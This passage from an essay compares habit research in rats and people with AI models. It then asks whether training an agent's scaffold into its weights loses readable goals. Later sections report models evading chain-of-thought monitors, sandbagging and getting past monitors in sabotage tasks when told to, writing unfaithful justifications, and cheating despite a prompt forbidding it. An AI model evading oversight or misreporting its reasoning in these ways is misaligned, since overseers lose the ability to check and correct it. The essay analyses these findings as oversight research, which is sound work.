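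Barnes, Kubota and colleagues (2005), in *Activity of striatal neurons reflects dynamic encoding and recoding of procedural memories*, studied what happens in the brain during this process. They recorded neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in habits, while seven rats ran through a T-shaped maze. A sound indicated whether the chocolate was in the left or right arm. The rats ran about 40 times a day and kept practising long after their accuracy had levelled off. The researchers then reduced the reward for four rats and withheld it from the other three, and later restored it.

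Early in the rats' training, the neurons that responded to the task fired throughout the run. With practice, these neurons came to fire mostly near the beginning and the end, while neurons that didn't respond to the task almost stopped firing during the runs. The share of firing that occurred in short bursts tied to particular events tripled. During extinction, these changes largely reversed and the rats made more mistakes. When the full reward returned, the rats' accuracy recovered quickly and the practised firing pattern came back with it.

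Someone who looked only at the extinction-phase recordings could have concluded that the habit was gone from the striatum. The quick recovery suggests that the brain had kept some trace of it, either there or elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues measured neurons' firing, which corresponds to a model's activations, but not the connections between neurons, which correspond to its weights. They leave open where in the circuit the changes began.

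The recovery was also easier than the original learning for reasons unrelated to the habit, since the rats already knew the maze and were used to running through it. A better comparison would be rats that knew the maze equally well but had never learned what the sounds meant. Relearning tests on models need a good comparison model for the same reason.

Smith, Graybiel and colleagues used light to quiet neurons containing a light-sensitive protein in the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of a rat's brain. The rats had practised a maze task so thoroughly that they kept running to a reward even after the researchers had made it unattractive. *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel's own review of this work, reports that quieting the neurons only during the runs reduced trips to the unwanted reward by about half. The rats behaved like rats that had not had the extra practice.

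A later part of the work gives the clearest evidence that the rats still had the old habit. According to *Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry*, the rats whose habit the light had disrupted developed a new one. When the researchers quieted the same region again while the rats were performing the new habit, the original habit returned.

A very short interruption of brain activity can disrupt a habit. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) used light to quiet the infralimbic cortex of mice just as they pressed a lever out of habit. The mice again became sensitive to changes in what pressing got them. This is a little like steering a model's activations at a few chosen tokens, except that the light affects many neurons at once and the researchers don't choose the direction in which each one changes.

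The infralimbic cortex affects fear as well as habits. *Modulation of medial prefrontal cortical activity using in vivo recordings and optogenetics* describes how this region suppresses fear after extinction by inhibiting the output of the amygdala, which is involved in fear responses. Quieting the region to weaken a habit might therefore also bring back an old fear.

### Old responses under time pressure

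People can also keep a habit that they never show under ordinary conditions. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, then practise for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols.

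After four days of practice, the participants learned the new keys in about 44 trials when they had no time limit. After minimal practice with a different set of symbols, they needed about 40. The difference was not statistically significant, so the four days seemed to have left no habit that could interfere with the new learning.

Then the researchers controlled how long people had to prepare each response. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone. When they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds in which accurate responses were possible, the rate of these errors was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

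Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a race between two responses. Seeing the symbol prepares the old response first, at time A, and the intended response replaces it later, at time B. Both times vary from trial to trial. If a person has to press at time t, and we ignore guesses and lapses, the probability of the old response is

P(old response at t) = P(A ≤ t) · P(B > t)

Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the new one after 500, with a standard deviation of 100. At 400 milliseconds, the old response is ready in 84% of trials and the new one is not yet ready in 84%, so the person presses the old key about 71% of the time. At 700 milliseconds, the new response is not ready in only 2% of trials, so the person almost never presses the old key. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person can perform nearly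 perfectly without time pressure and still prepare the old response every time.

Fourteen other people practised for 20,000 trials over 20 days. They needed 76 trials to learn the new keys even without a time limit, and they pressed the old keys more often when rushed. The extra practice may have strengthened the habit, but it had also made the old response faster, which in the race model is enough to produce more presses of the old keys. In the example, if the old response is ready after 300 milliseconds instead of 350, the chance of pressing the old key at 400 milliseconds rises from 71% to 82%, even though the new response is just as easy to prepare.

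A test that uses time pressure can expose one kind of habit and miss another. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a task in which people had to adjust to swapped keys with one in which they had to stop responding for a reward that had lost its value. People gave more old responses in the key-swapping task when they had very little time. In the reward task, habitual responses became more common as people got more time.

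### How easily do people form stubborn habits?

Most laboratory research on habits uses a stricter test than whether someone slips on a keyboard. Researchers train a person or animal to perform an action for a reward, make the reward worthless, and call the action a habit if it continues. Rats that have practised for long enough usually keep performing the action, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to get the same result with people.

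de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts. In one of them, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to their wrists by pressing a pedal with the matching foot. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that it could no longer give shocks. More practice should have made the students keep pressing the unnecessary pedal, but it did not.

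Ninety-nine trials is little practice compared with the 4,000 in the key-swapping experiment. But de Wit and colleagues also tried twice, without success, to repeat the only published study in which longer training had produced a habit in people. That study had used three days of training. If healthy people rarely form rigid habits in such experiments, the results from rats may exaggerate how hard it is for people to change their behavior.

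More recent experiments have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to a loss of reward. Unexpectedly, people who played more actively were less likely to develop the habit, even though they practised more and received more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and about 30% in another.

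The test may also mistake deliberate choices for habits. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that researchers sometimes make the reward only slightly less attractive, so a person who still wants it a little has a good reason to continue. Rats may also be less rigid than they seem. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, well-practised rats ignore the loss of value only while researchers withhold the food during the test. They apparently adjust once pressing the lever delivers the food they no longer want.

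Habits outside the laboratory are often harder to change. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which people trained on a visual task for five days. A plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" disrupted the resulting habit, but the same kind of plan didn't break smoking habits. Nicotine is addictive, so these results don't cleanly compare a new habit with an old one. In another experiment, plans that named a replacement action reduced slips more than plans that only named what to avoid. Rana's results with forbidden words suggest that prompts should also name a replacement.

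Changing the circumstances may be easier than resisting the habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger a habit directly, even when the person isn't pursuing the goal it once served. Someone who buys a pastry at the station every morning might stop without any effort of will when she starts cycling to work. But she may still have the habit. If renewal works in people as it does in rats, she may buy a pastry again the next time she takes the train.

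Some researchers believe that people can change the old memory itself. On this view, recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, and a drug or new learning during that time can alter it before the brain stores it again. Early experiments, mostly on learned fear, seemed to support this, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. Even if the method works for fear, it might not work for a practised routine, which involves different parts of the brain. It is too early to call this a reliable way to erase a habit.

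### Where models resemble people and where they don't

People, animals and models can all stop showing a response while keeping whatever produces it. Rats returned to a habit they seemed to have replaced, and the model that Lee and colleagues had trained to stop using Korean relearned it quickly. But erasure is much harder to check in a person, because there is no earlier copy of her to compare with. The best available comparison is with other people, who differ from her in many ways.

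The four ways in which an extinguished response returns don't all have a counterpart in models:

| What brings the response back | Name in animals | Closest case in models |
|---|---|---|
| A rest | Spontaneous recovery | None, because stored weights don't change with time |
| The original surroundings | Renewal | The old training prompt restores a behavior that is absent without it |
| A free reward | Reinstatement | No close match, though unrelated training sometimes revives a behavior |
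| More practice | Rapid reacquisition | Brief retraining restores suppressed knowledge |

Renewal is the closest match. Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models seemed to have lost the unwanted behavior until they were given the training prompt or something similar, much as a rat seems to have lost a habit until it returns to the cage where it learned it. A model's context is text, so its owner can reproduce it exactly and test thousands of variations, whereas a psychologist cannot put someone back in the kitchen where she learned to smoke, with the same people around her. But a model encounters far more kinds of text than a rat does cages, and an owner who doesn't know the original prompt may never try the right one.

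It is harder to compare how fast habits return in people and models. Shiffrin and Schneider measured how long people took to learn the opposite of an old response. An owner could copy their experiment with two models, one that used to end its answers with questions and one that never did. The owner would train both to end every answer with a statement and see whether the old habit slows the training. In relearning tests, researchers instead bring the old behavior back, as Barnes and colleagues did with their rats. The number of trials also can't be compared with the number of training steps, because a person learns from one trial at a time, while a single training step can adjust a model's weights using many examples.

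The race between old and new responses suggests testing a repaired model both with and without written reasoning before its answer. A model takes no longer to produce a difficult token than an easy one, but many models can write out their reasoning first. If this reasoning gives the intended response time to replace the habit, the habit should appear more often when the model has to answer immediately. This is only an analogy, and a habit that shapes the reasoning itself might show the opposite pattern.

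The comparison with practised skills may be weakest when it comes to putting what was learned into words. Someone who learns golf from an instructor starts with verbal rules and may later find them hard to state. A student model in context distillation never had the rules in words, which fits the low confession rate of the AuditBench models trained on example conversations. Such a student is more like a child who picks up an accent from friends without being told how to pronounce the vowels.

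Golfers who putt worse after describing their putting resemble the models that performed worse when Wang and colleagues restored the old prompt, but the causes could be quite different. *Overthinking skilled motor performance* suggests that the golfers' memory for facts competes with their memory for procedures, whereas the models had never trained with the prompt in place. No-Context Anchoring retrains a model's reaction to instructions more directly than an instructor can retrain a golfer's.

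### How far the phone number comparison holds

Snell and colleagues' comparison works best in describing how practice removes a step. A person who has typed a number many times no longer has to recall the digits first. In one of their experiments, the teacher model wrote out each step of an eight-digit addition, and the student model learned to give only the answer. In both cases, practice replaces a slow procedure with a direct one, which frees time for something else.

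Typing a phone number works less well as a comparison for what is learned, because it repeats one fixed sequence, whereas a distilled prompt has to influence answers to thousands of different questions. Learning to be polite would be a better comparison for the prompt that Askell and colleagues distilled. The person typing the number probably still has it in her address book, and perhaps in her memory, but a distilled model has neither a record nor a memory of its prompt unless someone gives it the text again.

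Snell and colleagues tested a model on something similar to learning a friend's new number. They trained it to connect four tasks with four index numbers, so that [0], for example, meant one kind of classification. Then they shuffled the numbers and trained it again. Given the right new index, the model scored 70% on average, compared with 81% for a teacher that could read the instructions. Given an index that no longer matched the task, it scored 16% on that task, so its answers depended on the new numbers.

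This worked only when each index appeared with more than one kind of text during training. When each index always appeared with the same kind of text, the model scored 68% with the right index and 61% with the wrong one. It had learned to choose the task by the kind of text and largely ignored the index. People's habits can also become tied to incidental cues. Someone who has only ever typed a number on one keypad may struggle to type it on a different layout.

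The 16% might suggest that a model replaces an old association more completely than Shiffrin and Schneider's subjects did, but only a relearning test could show whether the old associations were gone from the weights. If the model relearned them unusually fast, that would suggest they had remained in the weights alongside the new ones.

### What a person can't do

OpenAI could undo GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version of the model, but a smoker has no copy of herself from before her first cigarette. If she did, restoring it would also erase everything she had learned since.

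A smoker has no complete record of how she learned the habit. She may remember when she started, but not every time she smoked after a cup of coffee. A developer who has kept a model's training data can train several versions of the model with different examples left out to find out which ones contributed to a behavior. Psychologists can control what a rat experiences in a maze, but they can't return the same rat to its earlier state and train it again.

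Nobody can read or adjust every connection in a person's brain. Even in rats, Smith and Graybiel quieted a whole population of neurons at once rather than adjusting individual connections. A developer can read every weight in a model, change any of them by an exact amount and undo the change if it doesn't help. But this advantage is limited because nobody knows what most of the weights do.

People have an advantage over most models because they keep learning while they act. When a driver rents a car with the gear stick on the other side, she gets some practice at the new movement each time she catches herself reaching the wrong way. A model with fixed weights can correct itself within a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same habit unless its owner trains it again or gives it a record of the mistake.

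## Does training scaffolds into weights give up the ability to read an agent's goals?

A written record of a mistake helps an agent avoid repeating it and lets the owner see what information the agent is using. Many agents also keep their goals and rules in written files. When a developer trains the scaffold into the weights, the agent stops using those files, so nobody can learn what it is set to do by reading them. How much this matters depends on how much of the agent's behavior the files explained.

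### Five parts of one agent

Suppose a travel company's agent has a scaffold with five parts. A goal file says "find the cheapest trip that meets the customer's needs". The agent writes a plan for each customer and keeps notes on past customers in a memory file. A routing rule sends refunds over $500 to an employee. Before the agent pays for a trip, code compares the trip's dates with those the customer gave. The company then trains all five parts into the model and runs it without them.

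| Part | What a reader can inspect before training | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The sentence, and a log of who changed it | A tendency to pick cheap trips, which shows only over many bookings |
| Plan | The steps for this customer, before the agent takes them | The steps themselves, and a written plan only if the model still writes one |
| Memory | Every stored note | Perhaps some of the facts, with no list of which |
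| Routing rule | The $500 limit and each refund it caught | A habit of handing over large refunds, with no stated limit |
| Final check | Code that runs on every booking | A habit of checking dates, which the model may skip |

The *Harness-Zero* results suggest how reliable such habits are. Code in the chemistry scaffold enforced a check of the final answer. On 47 tasks, the untrained student made this check only with the scaffold, and the trained student made it on 45 of them. Code in the application scaffold helped the student decide whether a task called for an action or an answer, and the trained student showed that behavior on 24 of 33 tasks. Checking on 45 of 47 tasks is very good for a habit, but a company that cares about the other two may still prefer to enforce the check in code.

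Ye, Lu and colleagues also trained one student on the data from all three scaffolds, so that no program had to choose a scaffold for each task. This joint student succeeded on 35.8% of tasks on average, compared with 44.3% for the three separately trained students, but did well above the untrained model. A company with a routing program can look up which set of rules was active when something went wrong, but it has no such log with the joint student.

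Memory is the part of a scaffold least suited to training. The legal model that Zhao and colleagues trained kept citing past cases after it had lost access to the case collection, and many of those cases were probably invented. Dennis and colleagues recommend putting lasting procedures into the weights and keeping temporary information in the prompt. Customer notes would then remain readable. But a goal is usually meant to last, so it would go into the weights, and a worried reader could no longer read the part they would want to check first.

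Training also changes what it takes to correct the agent. If the refund limit is in a prompt, the company can raise it to $600 by editing one number, and the next refund follows the new rule. If the rule is in the weights, Dennis and colleagues' fastest process takes 15–30 minutes to generate new conversations, 10–15 minutes to train and about 5 minutes to test the result on 50 conversations. The wait is short, but the company learns less about what it has changed. Comparing the old and new prompts shows that only one number is different. Retraining can shift any behavior, and 50 test conversations would cover at most 50 of the 2,381 routes through the insurance flowchart.

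### The case for written goals

The best-known argument for keeping an agent's goals in text comes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) discusses agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and repeatedly call a language model to act on them. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes, and anyone could have read his files to find out why.

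They argue that language agents avoid a problem that arises when a system learns its goal from rewards or examples. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it had no use for. Collecting keys had always helped it during training, so it hadn't learned that keys were useful only for opening chests. A designer can simply tell a language agent that it needs keys to open chests.

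This argument applies directly to scaffolds trained into weights. Suppose the cheapest trip in every training conversation happened to be with the same airline. A sentence in the goal file specifies that price is what matters. Deleting that sentence makes the goal ambiguous again, because a student that sees only the conversations could learn either to look for low prices or to favor the airline, and nothing in its training distinguishes the two. The company would discover which one it had learned only when another airline became cheaper.

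Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think that people, or weaker AI systems, could read the stored plans and stop an agent that was planning to seize power. They put numbers on the benefit, starting from an earlier estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the chance that humanity permanently loses control to advanced AI:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they succeed, and that the result is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. Smaller reductions, by a half and a quarter, give 1.9%. The reductions are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't support it. In these calculations, most of the claimed benefit comes from how easily people can specify a goal in words and how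 easily they can catch a bad plan by reading it.

Written goals also have a drawback, since anyone who can edit the file can give the agent a harmful goal. The philosopher Yum made a related objection in 2024, that making AI easier to align also makes it more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about humans losing control of AI. That is a fair reply, but a company has to worry about both misuse and loss of control. A rule in the weights is harder for anyone to change, including intruders and the owner.

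### The goal file was never the whole cause

One objection is that a sentence in a file does nothing until a model interprets it. "The cheapest trip that meets the customer's needs" leaves open whether a 5 a.m. flight meets them. The answer depends on what the model learned in training, which nobody can read. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires would fit into text.

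Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's inner workings remain unreadable, but they compare this to people, whose reasons we understand without being able to read their neurons. They also think it unlikely that a model would have goals of its own and slip them into its plans, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That reason was more plausible in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

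Their other answer is that the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so a model with a long-term plan would have to store it in the memory file, where people could read it. This holds for a plan, but a model can always favor one airline without remembering anything. The answer also fails once a company trains scaffolds into weights. If it retrains the agent every month on the agent's own conversations, a tendency can pass from one version to the next without appearing in any file. OpenAI's goblins probably spread partly this way.

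There is also evidence that models misreport why they do things. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, and the model then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that agents wouldn't get biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an AI travel agent reads messages from customers and pages from airlines, many of them written to influence it.

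Newer models also showed the effect. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. The 25% and 39% figures may understate how faithful the reasoning is. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

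Agents can also disobey a clear written instruction. The model that Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained with a faulty grader cheated in about half of its answers even when its prompt forbade cheating. Someone who had read only the prompt would have expected it not to cheat. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Written instructions have evidently become much harder for outsiders to override, but these tests don't measure how often a model disobeys its instructions because of its training.

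So reading the goal file isn't enough to know what an agent will do, but it still helps. An owner who can read it knows one cause of the agent's behavior and has to test for the others, whereas after training she has to test for all of them. She can also experiment by changing the goal and leaving the model alone. Whatever changes in the bookings then comes from the goal, and whatever stays the same probably comes from the model. Once both are in the weights, she can't vary one without retraining the other.

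### Reading the reasoning instead

An agent without a goal file may still write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The trained travel agent might write "this customer doesn't mind early flights, so I'll take the cheaper one", from which a reader can learn something about its goal. This only partly replaces a goal file, because the text appears after the agent has started a task and concerns that task alone. Correcting it doesn't change how the agent treats the next customer.

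*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from many organizations, calls chain-of-thought reasoning a unique opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave. It also says that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. Because the opportunity may be fragile, the paper asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

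Monitoring of this kind works best if a model can't easily control what it writes. In March 2026, models seemed to find this difficult, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described as reassuring. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

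Forkast, a trade publication, reports that control over the written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra at matched lengths, and that a monitor reading only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when Astra was trying to evade it. According to a passage of the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately short reasoning once it knew a monitor was present, even without being told to evade anything.

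OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the evidence justifies this confidence and whether all of the better behavior is good news. The doubt is reasonable, since a model that recognizes tests more often would also do better on them. Korbak, who was working at OpenAI by then, was also worried. The Stack quotes him as saying that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

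Showing a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Perhaps plausible explanations in the reasoning led it to classify violations as acceptable. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase. The result may not hold for other monitors, since two closely related models may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

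### Steps that no longer appear in writing

Developers can train reasoning into a model's weights just as they train in a prompt. Snell and colleagues taught a model to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps, which saved tokens but meant that readers could no longer see the steps. If a model multiplying 47 by 6 writes "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 48, total 288", anyone can find the error in the second step. If it writes only "288", nobody can see where it made the mistake. Similarly, a travel agent model trained this way might not show the step where it decided that the customer's budget was flexible.

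A model needs to write out its reasoning only when it can't do the work between one token and the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) therefore measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that got better at predicting text during pretraining also got better at reasoning without writing, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

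One of these design changes is recurrent depth, which Astra uses in part of its network. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once, so a long calculation has to continue in the written text. With recurrent depth, a group of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes anything. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use it.

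Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Several critics told Kahn they worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

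The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less monitorable, in one case by compressing it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method relies on mutual information, which for a given question is

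I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where Z is the reasoning, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent approves half of all refunds of a certain kind. Before reading anything, a monitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next decision. If the reasoning lets the monitor predict the decision 90% of the time either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries 0.53 bits.

The formula would also give the full bit to reasoning that consists only of "I will approve this", because that removes all of the uncertainty, even though it gives no reason for approving. Bakker and Anwar report that monitors got better at predicting unsafe answers, including for models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. That is useful for stopping a bad action, but a reader who wants to know the agent's goal also needs to learn why it acts.

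### Keeping part of it readable

A company can train a document into a model and still publish it. Anthropic has done so with Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Outsiders can test a model against a published document. For users under 18, OpenAI turned the principles in its Model Spec into more specific rules and tested Astra in six areas, such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the scores don't measure how often the model breaks the rules in normal use.

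Tests based on a document can find rules the model failed to learn, but they will miss habits the document doesn't mention. For example, someone testing ChatGPT against its written instructions would not have counted how often it mentioned goblins.

A list of behaviors taken from the scaffold, like the one in *Harness-Zero*, is more precise. For the travel agent, a developer could write detectors that check whether it compares the dates and hands over refunds above $500, and run them on each new version. She would want to test refunds of $499 and $501, because the exact limit is what the agent is most likely to have learned badly. But a detector only shows how often the agent did something in the tests, not what it is aiming at in a case nobody listed.

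Simplifying the scaffold without training it into the weights is the alternative that leaves the most for a person to read. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) convert multi-agent workflows into a skill, a set of instructions and tools that a single agent consults while it works. They always keep the tools and factual knowledge, and always drop the machinery that passed messages between agents. They keep the instructions about which steps to take, and in what order, only if those are likely to help.

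To decide this, Xu, Fang and colleagues run an agent several times on the same problem and compare every pair of runs. They calculate

F = 1 − ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation between how differently two runs behaved and how differently they scored. Suppose two runs use the same statistical method and both score 0.8, while a third uses another method and scores 0.3. The runs that differ in method are exactly the ones that differ in score, so ρ is 1 and F is 0. The method clearly matters, and it makes sense to keep the instructions about it. If instead the two runs with the same method score 0.8 and 0.3, and the third scores 0.8, F is 1.5 and the instructions would probably get in the way.

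The same instructions can help or hurt depending on what counts as success. On one set of problems, they raised the normalized score by 19.6 points when scoring was based on choosing the right method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when scoring was based on numerical error. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of keeping the instructions fell as F rose (correlation −0.80).

The owner can read and edit the resulting skill file, and a change takes effect the next time the agent uses it. However, the agent must process the file again on every task, which training the instructions into the weights avoids. The file also becomes less informative when the converter drops instructions, because the agent then chooses its own route. Xu, Fang and colleagues measure performance and cost, but not whether someone who has read the file can predict what the agent will do.

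### An experiment that would decide it

This dispute is partly about values. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, holds that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Someone who believes that customers are owed a readable rule won't change her mind because auditors did well on a test. But the dispute is also about facts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument works only if people who can read an agent's goal predict its behavior much better than people who can't. Their critics expect the difference to be small, because so much of the behavior depends on the model.

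Researchers could test this by writing 40 goals for the same model and building two versions of an agent for each goal. In one version, they would keep the goal in a file. In the other, they would train the goal into the weights by context distillation and delete the file. Both versions would have identical tools, memory and checks. The researchers would first confirm that the two versions behave alike on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, auditors might do better with one version simply because it pursued its goal more consistently.

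Before making the two versions, they would also train half of the models to have a tendency that conflicts with the goal, such as preferring one airline. This would test the critics' point because the preference would not appear in the goal file.

The auditors would know neither the goals nor which models had the extra tendency. One group would get the agent and be able to read its files, and a second would get the same agent without access to its files. A third would get the version with the goal in its weights, along with tools like those in AuditBench. All three groups would have the same amount of time. AuditBench can't be used for this comparison because all of its hidden behaviors are in the weights, and it has no matching agents with the same behavior in a file.

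It would be a mistake to score the auditors on whether they can name the goal, since those with open files could just copy it. They should instead predict what the agent will do in new situations, including some where the goal and the airline preference point to different trips. These invented results show how the two sides could come out:

| Share of correct predictions | If written goals matter most | If the model matters most |
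|---|---|---|
| Goal in a file, file open | 90% | 65% |
| Goal in a file, file closed | 65% | 60% |
| Goal in the weights | 60% | 60% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows shows how much harder it is to read the goal once it is trained into the weights. The errors in the top row show how much was missing from the file to begin with. The gap between the lower two rows would show whether a goal is harder to discover by testing once it is in the weights. Comparing the models with and without the airline preference would show how quickly a hidden tendency makes the file misleading.

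The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 70% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.15² ≈ 118

independent predictions in each group. Several predictions about one agent aren't independent, because an auditor who misunderstands it will get most of them wrong. Forty agents with ten questions each would therefore tell them much more than four agents with a hundred.

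Afterwards, the researchers could ask an owner to change each goal, for example from the cheapest trip to the shortest. They would record how long it took until the agent followed the new goal in 95% of tasks, and which other behaviors changed along the way. Editing a file should be much faster than changing the weights. But if an agent kept choosing the cheapest trips after its file was edited, the old goal must have been in the model as well, and the file accounted for less of the agent's behavior than its owner thought.
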